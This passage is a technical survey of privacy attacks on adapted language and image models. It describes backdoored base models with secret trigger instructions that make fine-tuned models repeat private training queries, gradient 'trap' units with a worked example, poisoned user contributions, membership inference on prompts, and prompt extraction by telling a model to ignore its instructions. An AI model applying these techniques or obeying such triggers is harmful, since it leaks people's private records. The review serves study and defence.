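Images follow a similar pattern. Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, found that images reconstructed from the gradients of a LoRA-adapted image model often had patches in the wrong places. Their server had each participant train extra parameters that encode position. This cut the average squared error of the reconstruction roughly tenfold for small photographs sent one at a time. The server also needed an image generator trained on similar pictures.

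### Rare details and typical text

None of these experiments measured how often rare secrets can be recovered. Li, Wang and colleagues chose code and mathematics partly to avoid sensitive data. They tested two attacks that require no knowledge of the training examples: prompting the model with random web text and asking it to repeat a word forever. The second produced 25-token matches in 3.2% of cases, but most were lists of answer choices such as "(a) 15 (b) 16 (c) 17", and the researchers judged that none were real recoveries.

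Attacks through a model's outputs seem to recover typical text more easily. Barbero and colleagues found that OLMo 2 was more likely to reproduce examples if variants of them appeared often in the fine-tuning data, or if similar text had appeared earlier in training. A patient's unusual history meets neither condition. To measure the risk to such details, a tester would have to plant artificial secrets in the training data and count how many the attack recovers.

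An attacker who already has most of a record is more likely to succeed. Du and colleagues describe an attack on records in which names and other personal details are masked. A second language model proposes candidates for each masked detail, which raises the success rate considerably.

Gradient attacks depend less on how common a detail is. The subspace test works the same way on a rare surname's tokens as on any others, and one appearance in the batch can be enough to identify them. The later checks of grammar and meaning might still reject a record number or an odd abbreviation, but the sentences used to evaluate these attacks contained few of either.

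## What if the attacker tampered with the base model or the training data?

In most of the attacks so far, the attacker studies the results of the hospital's training without interfering with it. An attacker who can alter the base model beforehand, or slip records into the adaptation data, can make the training leak more information.

The hospital has reason to care who published its base model, even though it never sends the publisher its notes. The publisher sets the weights from which the hospital's training starts, and those weights affect what the adapted model retains from the notes. After the training, the publisher needs only the access that other attackers need, either to the adapted model's weights or to its answers.

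Anyone with an account can upload a model to Hugging Face, a popular model-sharing site. *PreCurious* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways a user might end up with a malicious one. They might mistype a model's name, install a fake "newer version" registered under a real model's name, or download from a repository that an attacker has broken into. Attackers can also steal private fine-tuning data through the program code that comes with many models, according to *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The paper found that nearly half of the top 60 text-generation models on Hugging Face require users to run such code.

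### A unit that stores one record

In federated learning, a server can recover an input by dividing one gradient by another. An attacker who publishes a tampered base model can't do this directly, because they see only the finished model and not the gradients. Thousands of later updates would also normally obscure the effect of any single record. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) solves both problems with a unit that updates on one record and then switches off, so later updates don't change it.

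The unit takes an input vector x and outputs

h = max(0, w · x + b)

If w · x + b is negative, the output is zero and training leaves w and b unchanged. If it is positive, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes them by

Δw = −ηg · x, and Δb = −ηg

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to h. Dividing Δw by Δb gives x. The publisher chose the original w and b, so it can work out both changes from the finished weights.

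Suppose a record is x = (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), and the publisher has set w = (0.5, 2, 1) and b = −2. Then w · x + b = 0.4, so the unit is active. If ηg is 4, the training step subtracts (0.8, 3.6, 2) from w and 4 from b, which leaves w = (−0.3, −1.6, −1) and b = −6. The publisher later computes

(−0.8, −3.6, −2) / (−4) = (0.2, 0.9, 0.5)

and has the record. The new weights and bias are all negative, so no input made of non-negative numbers can activate the unit again. Another record, (0.4, 1, 0.3), would have activated the original unit with a value of 0.5. It now gives −8.02, and the stored record survives the rest of the training.

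This works only if g is large and positive. A negative g would make the unit easier to activate, and it would keep mixing in other records. Feng and Tramèr therefore connect the unit to the model's output through a very large weight. When the unit fires, its contribution outweighs the rest of the model's, so the predicted class is more or less random. g is positive when that class is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − 1/C for C classes, or 90% of the time for ten classes.

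The publisher must also choose b so that the unit fires on at least one record in the dataset but rarely on two in the same batch, since two would leave a mixture of both records. In practice, a rough idea of the data is enough to choose b, because a dataset is usually much larger than a batch.

### What the traps recovered

Feng and Tramèr first put 64 of these traps into a small three-layer network and trained it on CIFAR-10. Most of the recovered images they show are almost indistinguishable from the originals.

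Transformers are harder to attack this way, because a simple trap would catch single tokens from many different records. The researchers added signals for a token's position and for the record it came from, so that a group of traps would fire together on one record. From BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to classify short questions, they recovered whole sentences such as "how is easter sunday's date determined?", sometimes with stray words at the end. From ViT, an image model, they recovered recognisable greyscale images. Across these tasks they reconstructed dozens of training examples.

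The altered models were less accurate than ordinary ones. The researchers also used fewer traps than classes, and reported only the runs where the fine-tuned model still worked. The results therefore show that the theft is possible, but they don't measure how often it would succeed against a developer who chose their own settings.

The attack assumes full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent. An optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each weight's update separately, would distort the division. LoRA is a bigger obstacle. Sami and colleagues explain that a trap needs a trainable layer followed by an activation function (the "max" in the formula above), and LoRA's matrices typically aren't followed by one. Their attack, MineGrad, works on LoRA by altering the base model's position signals so that a single token dominates the gradient for each column of B. The attacker has to see the gradients,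 so MineGrad applies only to federated training.

An attacker without access to the weights can sometimes still recover the data stored in a trap. Feng and Tramèr recovered a CIFAR-10 image from the small network with fewer than 10,000 queries by finding the inputs at which a trap switched on. They had to send arbitrary numbers as input, which an ordinary text interface doesn't allow.

### Loose privacy guarantees

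The standard method of differentially private training limits the size of each record's gradient and adds random noise. The calculation of ε assumes a worst case in which one record moves a weight that no other record moves, and the attacker sees every training step. Real models seemed far from this worst case, so many developers have accepted loose guarantees, with ε above 8, believing that actual leakage would be much smaller.

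An attacker who tampers with the base model can deliberately create the worst case for leakage. Feng and Tramèr built a trap that activates only on one record chosen in advance. If that record is in the training data, almost all of its permitted gradient goes to the trap's weights whenever training uses it. The attacker then queries the finished model on that record and checks whether the scores have changed. This reveals with certainty whether the record was in the training data, unless the model was trained with differential privacy. In that case, the measured leakage still came close to the theoretical limit, even though the attacker saw only the finished model. They showed this on image classifiers with most of the weights frozen, which made the trap easier to build.

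The guarantee still holds, but at ε = 8 it rules out very little. A hospital using an untrusted base model can no longer assume that the real leakage is lower than the guarantee allows.

### Helping ordinary membership inference

Another paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024), describes a simpler attack. The publisher of the base model already holds some records and wants to know whether a developer will fine-tune on them. Before releasing the model, the publisher trains it to have an abnormal loss on those records.

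For CLIP, a model that links images and text, the researchers raised the loss on the target records. Fine-tuning then sharply lowers the loss on the records it uses, while the loss on the others stays high. It was hard to raise the loss of language models very high, so the researchers made them memorise the target records instead. Fine-tuning refreshes the model's memory of the records it uses, and the model tends to forget the rest. In both cases, the researchers also trained on ordinary data to keep the model useful.

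The table gives the share of members found at 1% FPR.

| Model and target records | Ordinary base | Altered base |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 images | 2.6% | 13.1% |
| CLIP, ImageNet photographs | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| GPT-Neo (125 million parameters), personal details | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| ClinicalBERT, invented patients with rare diseases | 2.4% | 93.3% |

The attacks on CLIP used LiRA with 16 shadow models, while the attacks on the language models used only the loss. The personal details were canaries that each appeared ten times in the fine-tuning data, which makes them easier to detect than a record that appears once. The ClinicalBERT test had only 75 target records, too few to measure an FPR of 1% precisely.

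A developer would have had little reason to suspect these models. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the altered CLIP had an accuracy of 74.8%, against 75.0% for the original. Before fine-tuning, the altered ClinicalBERT had a much lower loss on medical notes than the original (1.42 against 5.01), so a hospital comparing the two would have preferred the altered one. The attack on GPT-Neo also exposed people whom the publisher hadn't targeted, finding 66.4% of the members among other records of the same kind.

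PreCurious doesn't require target records. Liu and colleagues assume that the publisher has similar text, such as other hospitals' notes, and trains the base model on it before release. This improves the attack that subtracts the base model's loss. The base model has already learned the field's vocabulary, so fine-tuning mainly teaches it the individual records, and the difference in loss becomes a better indicator of membership.

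The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 with LoRA for 20 epochs. Tampering with the base model raised the share of members found at a 1% false positive rate from 3.1% to 17.4% on the Enron emails, and from 26.6% to 52.7% on medical abstracts. For a fair comparison, the attacker with the ordinary base had the same extra text and used it to train a separate reference model. With full fine-tuning on the abstracts, the attack found 90.2% of members without any tampering. In a similar test on adapters, tampering with the base made almost no difference to an attacker who looked only at the adapted model's loss.

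The best way for a malicious publisher to prepare the base model depends on when the developer will stop training. If training runs for a fixed number of epochs, giving the model a head start leads to more memorisation. If training stops once the model reaches a target quality, the publisher can get more memorisation by damaging the base slightly, because the developer then needs more passes over the data to reach the target. The publisher can influence the stopping rule by recommending training settings in the model's documentation.

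Liu and colleagues also report that PreCurious extracted three email addresses from a model trained with differential privacy at ε = 0.05, whereas an attack on a model adapted from an ordinary base extracted none. The attacker had a published copy of the dataset with the addresses masked. This is weak evidence against differential privacy, because at that ε one record can change the probability of any outcome by only about 5% (plus δ). The addresses may have appeared in several emails, which a guarantee for single records doesn't cover, or the surrounding text may have made them easy to guess.

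### A base model that later repeats the developer's data

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, studied a publisher who wants the text of the records and can only send questions to the adapted model. The publisher trains the base model to respond to a secret instruction by repeating a user query (a question or request) from its training data that begins with a given word. After a developer fine-tunes the model on private queries, the same instruction makes it repeat those queries.

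The researchers tested four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each for five epochs on 5,000 question-and-answer examples, either general or financial, almost none of which had appeared in the publisher's data. The attacker extracted 94.9% of the queries word for word from Qwen2.5-32B. This figure is an upper bound because the attacker knew every opening word and how many queries began with it, and made about a million attempts.

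In a more realistic test, the attacker guessed common opening words from public datasets and made 2,000 attempts with each. The best result was 76.3%, and many others were above 50% with only 50 candidate words. With just 15,000 attempts, the attacker extracted 39.6% of the general queries from Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 9.1% from a model without the hidden training.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026) got much lower rates with the same attack in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*. They ran it on the financial data with four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and recovered 1.0% to 5.7% of the queries, even though they also counted near-verbatim copies. For both Qwen models, the rate was lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. Furukawa and Oprea made far fewer attempts and fine-tuned for three epochs instead of five, which could explain part of the gap. The financial queries are also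 short, averaging 12 tokens, and models that had never trained on them could already produce similar text. Some exact matches may therefore be lucky guesses, which become more common as the number of attempts grows.

A publisher may not know which services use its model. Zhang and colleagues found that the publisher can check by adding about 50 copies of a nonsense question with a fixed nonsense answer to the base model's training data, then asking a service that question. After fine-tuning, the Qwen model still gave the fixed answer 99% of the time and the Llama model 81%.

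### Poisoned contributions from users

A trustworthy base model doesn't protect against an attacker who can contribute to the adaptation data. Many developers fine-tune on conversations with their users, so an attacker can contribute by becoming a user. Furukawa and Oprea tested whether such an attacker could extract other people's contributions without knowing the base model or seeing any output probabilities.

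The attacker contributes ordinary questions with their answers. For each question, the attacker also contributes a second exchange in which the user asks for a question on its topic, such as quadratic equations, and the response is that question. Fine-tuning on these exchanges teaches the model to answer such requests with questions from its training data. The attacker later asks for questions on about 400 topics, concentrating on the ones that yield the least predictable text.

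The researchers added 50, 100 or 200 poisoned records to 5,040 ordinary ones. The table gives the share of other people's questions that the attack recovered almost word for word.

| Model and data | No poison | 50 records | 100 records | 200 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, mathematics | 2.4% | 8.8% | 8.4% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics and code | 1.9% | 5.9% | 6.1% | 6.9% |
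| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics and code | 1.2% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.5% |

Making ten times as many attempts raised the rate for Qwen2.5-7B on the mathematics data from 6.5% to 19.3%. A larger dataset gave little protection. With 100 poisoned records, the rate stayed between 6.5% and 7.5% as the mathematics dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples.

The poisoned questions in these tests came from the same dataset as the questions to be recovered, which favoured the attacker. When a chatbot wrote the attacker's questions instead, as would happen if the developer collected its own chat logs, the rate for Qwen2.5-14B fell from 8.4% to 3.5%, still above the 2.4% without poisoning. On the financial data, poisoning did not improve the attack on either Qwen model.

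"Almost word for word" means a character similarity of at least 0.75 or 0.80, depending on the dataset. A mathematics problem recovered at that level is close to complete, but the recovered copy of a patient's note could score as high and still have the wrong name and date.

### Checking the source

Developers can get their base model directly from an organisation they trust. Wen and colleagues also recommend that publishers release checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents that change if anyone alters the file. A checksum would expose a tampered copy released under a familiar name. It wouldn't protect against poisoned contributions, or against an original publisher who is the attacker, as in Zhang and colleagues' scenario. Neither group measured how well these precautions work in practice.

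### Testing the model before use

Ordinary benchmarks are unlikely to reveal the tampering. The hidden training left Qwen2.5-7B's score on a general knowledge test unchanged at 71.3% and slightly improved its ability to follow instructions.

Zhang and colleagues asked fine-tuned models for their training data in plain language. When the secret instruction was an ordinary sentence, a differently worded request still extracted 26.7% of the queries, compared with 4.6% from a clean model, so a developer might have noticed something wrong. When the secret instruction was a string of nonsense, the string extracted 35.9% of the queries but the plain request extracted only 6.2%, and a developer can't count on guessing the string.

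### Training further, or training differently

The hidden behaviour survived further fine-tuning in Zhang and colleagues' test. Extraction generally improved with each epoch, presumably because the model was memorising the private data better, and levelled off after seven or eight. Wen and colleagues' attack also remained strong after 20,000 steps. Adding 1,000 examples of refusals to harmful requests didn't stop extraction. It made one model refuse somewhat more often, but the attacker could discard the refusals and try again.

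LoRA gives mixed protection. With the altered GPT-Neo, it reduced the share of members that Wen and colleagues found from 87.4% to 32.6%, compared with only 2.0% for LoRA on an ordinary base. Combining LoRA with 4-bit compression of the frozen weights during training reduced the altered model's figure to 4.9%, with a somewhat higher loss. LoRA made little difference against Zhang and colleagues' attack.

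An easier change is to train only on the responses. By default, some popular training software also trains the model to predict the users' queries, which lets it memorise them. Zhang and colleagues scored each attempt by how much of a real query it reproduced, counting from the start of the query. For Qwen2.5-7B, leaving the queries out of the loss cut the average best score in ten attempts from 63.5% to 14.3%, below the 27.4% for a clean model trained in the usual way. In Furukawa and Oprea's test on mathematics, the same change cut the recovery rate for the poisoned Qwen2.5-7B from 6.5% to 1.7%. A hospital could leave its notes out of the loss when training a model to turn notes into diagnoses, but not when training a model to write notes, because the notes are then the responses.

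Differential privacy nearly eliminated extraction in Zhang and colleagues' test, but it also ruined the model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems.

| Training | Best match in ten attempts | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 83.0% | 14.0% |
| ε = 100 | 4.2% | 4.6% |
| ε = 8 | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| ε = 4 | 3.0% | 1.2% |

This attack relies on ordinary memorisation, which even a little noise disrupts, so ε = 100 stopped it almost as well as ε = 4. A guarantee that loose would offer practically no protection against Feng and Tramèr's traps, which concentrate a record's whole influence on a few weights.

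### Filtering contributions

Developers who collect data from users can screen it before training. Furukawa and Oprea tested three programs that look for unusual text, along with a language model that judged whether each example was relevant, safe and suitable for training. They mixed 100 poisoned records with 5,040 ordinary ones. The best filter caught 39% of the poisoned records, and 63% of the records it flagged were ordinary. The language model caught 4%. The poisoned records are hard to filter because each one is a sensible exchange about mathematics with nothing false or harmful in it. Even the best filter would have left about 60 of them, and in the researchers' other tests 50 were often enough for the attack to work.

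## Are prompts safer than fine-tuned weights?

A hospital that doesn't want private records in its model's weights can adapt the model with a prompt instead, but the records then affect the prompt. In-context learning copies the records into the prompt. Soft prompts and their equivalent for image models, pixel patterns called visual prompts, are only trained on the records.

Simple attacks usually detect in-context examples more easily than fine-tuning records. Soft prompts have done well against simple attacks, but so have some fine-tuned models that later proved vulnerable to stronger ones.

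### Examples in the prompt

In *On the Privacy Risk of In-context Learning*, Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2-XL prompts containing four labelled examples each. Their attack uses only the probability that the model assigns to a record's correct label. This probability tends to be higher for a record in the prompt, because the model's input contains that record and its label.

They tested classifying news topics (AG News), film reviews (SST-2) and question types (TREC), and judging whether one statement follows from another (CommitmentBank). For each task, they tried 1,000 prompts and kept the 50 most accurate. They then fine-tuned the same model to roughly the same accuracy. The table shows the share of members found at a 1% false positive rate.

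| Task | Records used for fine-tuning | Found in prompts (4 examples) | Found in fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 512 | 43.3% | 1.1% |
| CommitmentBank | 16 | 38.2% | 11.1% |
| SST-2 | 5,536 | 22.5% | 1.8% |
| TREC | 32 | 4.9% | 2.3% |

The results varied widely from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points on AG News. On TREC, the order reversed at a 10% false positive rate, where the attack found more of the fine-tuning records (25.8%) than of the prompt examples (22.1%).

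Part of the gap probably comes from the amount of data, since the prompts held only four examples. Among the fine-tuned models, the two trained on the fewest records leaked the most. The comparison is still useful to a developer who needs a certain accuracy and can reach it with either prompting or fine-tuning.

The study by Duan and colleagues is much weaker evidence that fine-tuned weights are safe, because they trained only GPT-2-XL's last layer and a classification head, and their attack didn't use a reference model. When Ilić and colleagues fully fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, the EZ-MIA attack, which compares a model with its base, identified nearly every member of the training data at the same false positive rate.

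*Last One Standing* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) added LoRA and soft prompts to the comparison, again at similar accuracy. The researchers adapted GPT-2-XL to sort encyclopaedia entries into 14 categories, using 4 in-context examples, 300 training records for LoRA or 800 for a soft prompt. At a 1% false positive rate, the loss attack identified 52.0% of the in-context examples but only about 1% of the records used to train LoRA or the soft prompt, which is no better than guessing. Stronger attacks do better on LoRA models. Using eight in-context examples instead of four reduced the leakage, but the model's maximum input length limits how many examples a developer can add.

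Larger models usually leak more when fine-tuned, but Duan and colleagues found the opposite with prompts. When they compared prompts of similar accuracy, the smallest GPT-2 leaked more than GPT-2-XL. They suggest that larger models generalise better from a few examples, and so respond more similarly to texts inside and outside the prompt.

### Attacks that need only text

Hiding a model's output probabilities doesn't protect in-context examples. *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests four attacks that use only the model's written answers. The attacker already has the record being tested and its correct label.

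- The gap attack labels a record a member if the model classifies it correctly.
- The inquiry attack asks the model whether it has seen the text before.
- The repeat attack supplies the first three words and checks how close in meaning the model's continuation is to the real text.
- The brainwash attack presents the record with a wrong answer, over and over, and counts the repetitions until the model gives that answer too.

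The brainwash attack works even if the service allows only a fixed list of answers. Suppose the hospital's prompt contains a patient's note with the diagnosis "pneumonia". The attacker repeatedly sends the note followed by "Diagnosis: gout". The model will usually need more repetitions before it answers "gout" than it would for a note that isn't in the prompt.

With one example in the prompt, the brainwash attack was more than 97% accurate against a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on two of the three datasets. Guessing would be 50% accurate. The inquiry attack reached 87.5% against LLaMA on AG News but was close to guessing against OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The repeat and brainwash attacks still worked on GPT-3.5, where the best result on TREC was above 80%.

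Adding examples to a prompt made each one harder to detect, and detection also depended on an example's position. In a GPT-3.5 prompt with six examples, one attack was right 63.8% of the time about the first example and 60.8% about the third. Wen and colleagues connect this difference to earlier findings that language models make less use of the middle of a long input. Later releases of GPT-3.5 weren't consistently safer, and the repeat attack worked better on them.

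All four attacks assume that the service uses the same examples for every request. If it picked new ones each time, an attacker could not build up evidence about a fixed prompt.

### Stealing the text of the prompt

An attacker who doesn't have the record can try to obtain the prompt. The direct way is to tell the model to ignore its instructions and print everything it was given. The indirect way, called inversion, is to infer the prompt from the model's outputs. A prompt shifts the probability of every possible next token, and an attacker can train a second model to reconstruct a likely prompt from those shifts or from a collection of ordinary answers. Inversion queries can look harmless, so a filter for suspicious requests may miss them.

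*ContextLeak* (Choi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested direct requests on Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4.1. It tried two kinds of protective instruction, and a stronger defence in which GPT-5 checked each answer and blocked it if it seemed to reveal private information. Direct requests could get past the instructions, but the GPT-5 check stopped them on all three models.

None of the defences stopped membership inference, a narrower attack that tests whether a particular record is in the prompt. In half the trials, Choi and colleagues replaced one private example with a canary, a string of 64 random hexadecimal digits with a label attached. They then asked the model to classify the string. The model answered with an ordinary label such as 1 or 0, so the checker did not block it, but the label revealed whether the canary was in the prompt almost every time. The canary was designed to stand out,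 so detecting it is much easier than recovering an unknown patient's note.

### Soft prompts

A soft prompt contains no readable text, but its effect on the model's answers can still reveal whether an example was in the prompt's training data. *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs* (Wang, Xu et al., 2025) tested soft prompts for RoBERTa, a small language model, with the membership inference attack LiRA. The attack's AUC on SST-2 was 0.5610, and training the prompt with differential privacy at ε = 8 lowered it to 0.5258.

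These leaks are small, but Wang and colleagues used only eight shadow models, so LiRA's estimate of each record's difficulty was rough. SST-2 is also hard to attack because it has many short examples and only two classes. Marek and colleagues' attack on prefix tuning used a well-matched shadow model and was almost perfect.

### Visual prompts

Wu, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Prompts in Visual Prompt Learning*, studied prompts that form a 30-pixel-wide border around each image. The developer trains the border but not the image model. Each prompt has 69,840 numbers, about 0.08% as many as in the largest of the three image models they used, but the prompts still leaked both individual records and facts about the whole dataset.

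The membership inference tests used prompts trained on 2,000 images each for 1,000 epochs. The best attack was 93.2% accurate on a set of face photographs, in a test with equal numbers of members and non-members. The paper doesn't report how many members the attack found at a low false positive rate. Overfitting explains much of the result, since the gap between a prompt's training and test accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with the attack's success. On CIFAR-10, increasing the training set from 2,000 to 5,000 images cut the attack's accuracy from 86.6% to 64.0%.

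Property inference means working out a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the share of men. The attacker, who has the prompt itself, trains many shadow prompts on datasets with known properties, then trains a classifier to predict the property from a prompt. Wu and colleagues' classifier always correctly identified whether a prompt was trained on 500 or 2,000 images. It picked the correct share of men from five options between 10% and 90% in 90.25% of cases.

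Adding random noise to the finished prompt stopped membership inference but not property inference. On CIFAR-10, noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 made the membership attacks roughly as accurate as guessing, even when the attacker trained on equally noisy shadow prompts, and the prompt's accuracy stayed above 41%. Hiding properties took far more noise, which in one case reduced the prompt's accuracy from 33.95% to 10.55%, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. An attacker who trained on noisy shadow prompts could still infer the size of the dataset when the noise had a standard deviation of 5.

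A likely reason is that a property affects many records at once. Changing a set of 2,000 photographs from 30% men to 70% means replacing 800 of them, which together affect the prompt much more than one photograph does. The property attack also reads all 69,840 numbers directly, whereas most of the membership attacks use only the model's outputs.

Differential privacy isn't designed to hide such properties either. A guarantee of ε for one record weakens to 800ε for a group of 800. Wu and colleagues tried differentially private training against membership inference, but the prompts lost too much accuracy even at ε = 20. They suspect the training sets were too small.

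### Voting with noise

The simplest way to reduce the influence of one in-context example is to use several prompts with different examples and combine their answers. When Duan and colleagues averaged the outputs of 50 prompts, their attack's success fell to about the level of guessing, and accuracy on SST-2 rose from an average of 85.4% for single prompts to 90.4%. But each query then needs 50 runs of the model, and averaging doesn't guarantee protection against a better attack, though adding noise to a vote can.

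Suppose the hospital divides 20 example notes into ten sets of two and puts each set in its own prompt. For a new note, seven prompts produce "pneumonia" and three produce "heart failure". The system adds a random number to each count, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. If the two numbers are −1.1 and +0.8, the noisy counts are 5.9 and 3.8, and the system returns "pneumonia".

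Each patient's note is in only one set, so replacing it changes at most one vote. At worst, the counts become 6 and 4. The difference between the two random numbers has a standard deviation of 2√2, or about 2.83, so the chance that the system returns "pneumonia" is

Φ((7 − 3) / 2.83) ≈ 92% before the change, and Φ((6 − 4) / 2.83) ≈ 76% after it.

One patient's note raises the chance of "heart failure" from 8% to 24%. Ignoring δ, a guarantee of ε = 1 would not allow the probability to triple.

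With more prompts, the system can add more noise and still be more accurate. Suppose 200 prompts split 140 to 60, the same proportions as before, and the noise has a standard deviation of 20. "Heart failure" now wins only 0.23% of the time, and changing one vote raises this by a factor of about 1.25, to 0.29%.

Each answer weakens the privacy guarantee, so a service that holds a vote for every request must eventually stop answering or accept a larger ε. *Flocks of Stochastic Parrots* (Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) describes PromptPATE, which avoids this problem by voting only while it builds a new prompt.

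1. Make 200 prompts, each with a different private example.
2. Have them vote, with noise, on labels for up to 500 public texts. Skip texts on which they disagree too much, because those votes reveal more.
3. Test the newly labelled texts as examples, using other newly labelled texts to measure accuracy, and put the best one in a new prompt.
4. Let users query only the new prompt.

The finished prompt contains a public text and a label chosen by noisy vote, so someone who steals its wording gets no private record. The table shows accuracy with a small version of GPT-3 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

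| Task | No example | PromptPATE | Best private example | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 76.3% | 88.8% | 93.8% | 0.178 |
| AG News | 62.0% | 71.7% | 78.2% | 0.248 |
| TREC | 40.7% | 52.8% | 58.7% | 0.281 |
| DBpedia (encyclopaedia entries) | 44.2% | 80.3% | 85.6% | 0.194 |

The public texts in these tests came from the same source as the private ones. With news articles as the public texts instead, accuracy on DBpedia fell to 74.6%, still far above the result without an example.

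These tasks all have a short list of possible answers. Free text is harder, because the model rarely writes the same sentence in response to ten different prompts. One method, embedding-space aggregation, turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, averages the vectors and adds noise. It then compares the noisy average with several answers the model wrote without private examples, and returns the closest one. The final wording therefore never comes from a prompt that contains private data, but it is also limited to what the model could write without that data.

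### Private soft prompts

Soft prompts are numbers, so a developer can train them with the standard differentially private method. Duan and colleagues did this with RoBERTa at ε = 8. Accuracy on SST-2 was 92.3%, compared with 95.6% without privacy. On a harder test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 75.2%, compared with 82.5% without privacy and 82.9% for private LoRA. They set δ to 1/N for N records, which is loose because a procedure that published one random record in full would satisfy it.

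Training a soft prompt requires gradients from the model, so the model and the data have to be on the same machine. If the model belongs to an outside provider, a hospital would normally have to send its records to that provider. Wang and colleagues designed POST to avoid this.

1. The provider trains a much smaller model to imitate its large one. For Llama 2, they went from 32 layers to 2.
2. The hospital trains a soft prompt on the small model, with differential privacy if it wishes, and sends the provider only the prompt.
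3. The provider uses public text to train a new prompt for the large model.

The last step minimises

L = (1 − α)L₁ + αL₂

where L₁ measures how far the prompted large model's outputs are from those of the prompted small model, and L₂ compares the change that each prompt makes to its own model's outputs. L₂ matters most when the small model is poor, because copying its answers would also copy its mistakes.

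On SST-2 at ε = 8, the prompted small model had an accuracy of 71.0%. The large model reached 89.9% with the transferred prompt, close to the 90.6% from private training on the large model itself. Reusing the small model's prompt unchanged gave only 53.6%. But the results depended on the public text. On a set of short opinion phrases, accuracy was 68.9% with one public dataset and 80.2% with another, and a provider without the private data would have trouble choosing between them.

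Without differential privacy, POST keeps the records on the hospital's computers but still gives the provider a prompt trained on them. The provider could then run membership attacks like LiRA on that prompt.

### Auditing the guarantees

An audit attacks a private system many times and calculates the smallest ε that could explain the attack's success. If this is larger than the ε the developer claims, the system violates its guarantee. *SnapAudit* (Xia, Liu and Xiong, 2025) made such audits possible with fewer model runs by separating the model's answers from the noise. It recorded 10,000 answers, with and without a canary in the prompt, then simulated 400,000 noisy votes without running the model again.

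For noisy voting on AG News, the ε measured from the final labels alone was 0.94 when the claimed ε was 1, and 7.88 when the claimed ε was 8. An attacker who asks directly about a well-chosen canary can therefore learn almost as much as the guarantee allows.

Xia and colleagues also found two mistakes in published designs. One was setting the amount of noise with a common formula that isn't valid for large ε. At a claimed ε of 16, the audit measured an ε as high as 17.34.

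The other error was in embedding-space aggregation, which averages one vector from each of T sets of examples. The vectors have length 1 and can point in opposite directions, so replacing one record can move one vector by up to 2 and the average by up to 2/T. The original analysis assumed the average could move by at most 1, which is true with two or more sets. With only one set, the system adds half the noise it needs, and the audit measured an ε of 25.22 when the claimed value was 16.

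Choi and colleagues audited noisy voting with ten sets of two examples and found that leakage rose with the claimed ε but levelled off well below it. They attribute this to the division into sets, which protects records even without noise. Their audits used about 100 queries, too few to confirm a large ε, so the audit method may explain some of the gap. Accuracy also levelled off early. Even without noise, it stayed below that of an ordinary prompt, which contained all 20 examples instead of two.

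## When can a leakage measurement be trusted?

A membership test compares a model's behaviour on members and non-members. The difference measures leakage only if a model trained on neither group would behave similarly on both. If the members are old notes and the non-members are new ones, an attack can score well just by telling old notes from new.

### Old articles and new ones

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that this error can make a nearly useless attack look good. They tested five attacks on Pythia models, which were pretrained on a public collection of texts called the Pile. With non-members from the Pile's own held-back test set, every AUC was below 0.6 except on GitHub code. They then replaced the Wikipedia non-members with articles from August 2023 or later, although the members all dated from before March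 2020. For the 12-billion-parameter model, this change alone raised the AUC of the attack that subtracts a reference model's loss from 0.579 to 0.796.

The researchers attribute the rise to the later articles sharing less wording with the Pile. More than 30% of the seven-word sequences in the original non-members also appeared in the Pile, compared with 13.9% in the later articles, so the later articles were less familiar to the model. A difference in dates isn't necessary for this effect, since the AUC of Min-K% on medical papers also rose, from 0.512 to 0.792, when the researchers kept only the non-members with little overlap.

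In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tried to separate members from non-members without querying any model. Their "blind" methods used only the texts themselves, such as which words they contained. These methods beat the best reported attacks on eight published test sets. The table gives the share of members found on three of those sets.

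| Test set | Allowed FPR | Best attack on a model | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA: Wikipedia events before 2017 and after 2023 | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Books from Project Gutenberg | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv papers from February and March 2023 | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

On WikiMIA, a rule that checked only the latest date mentioned in each text found 52.3%. Even with a one-month gap, the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain certain terms, including "GPT-4", the name of a model OpenAI released that month. The attacks may still have detected some real membership, but their scores aren't evidence of it when a method with no access to the model does better. *SoK* (2024), a review of membership tests on language models, found strong differences of this kind in all six after-the-fact test sets it examined.

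### Splitting the data at random

Fine-tuning tests can avoid this problem because the tester usually has the whole dataset and can choose at random which records to train on. A record's date, topic and source then predict membership only by chance. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) compares tests with random membership to randomised controlled trials. Tests without random membership are more like observational studies, and have to correct for differences between members and non-members.

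A blind classifier, like the one that cast doubt on SAMA's result for GitHub code, is a cheap check on any split.

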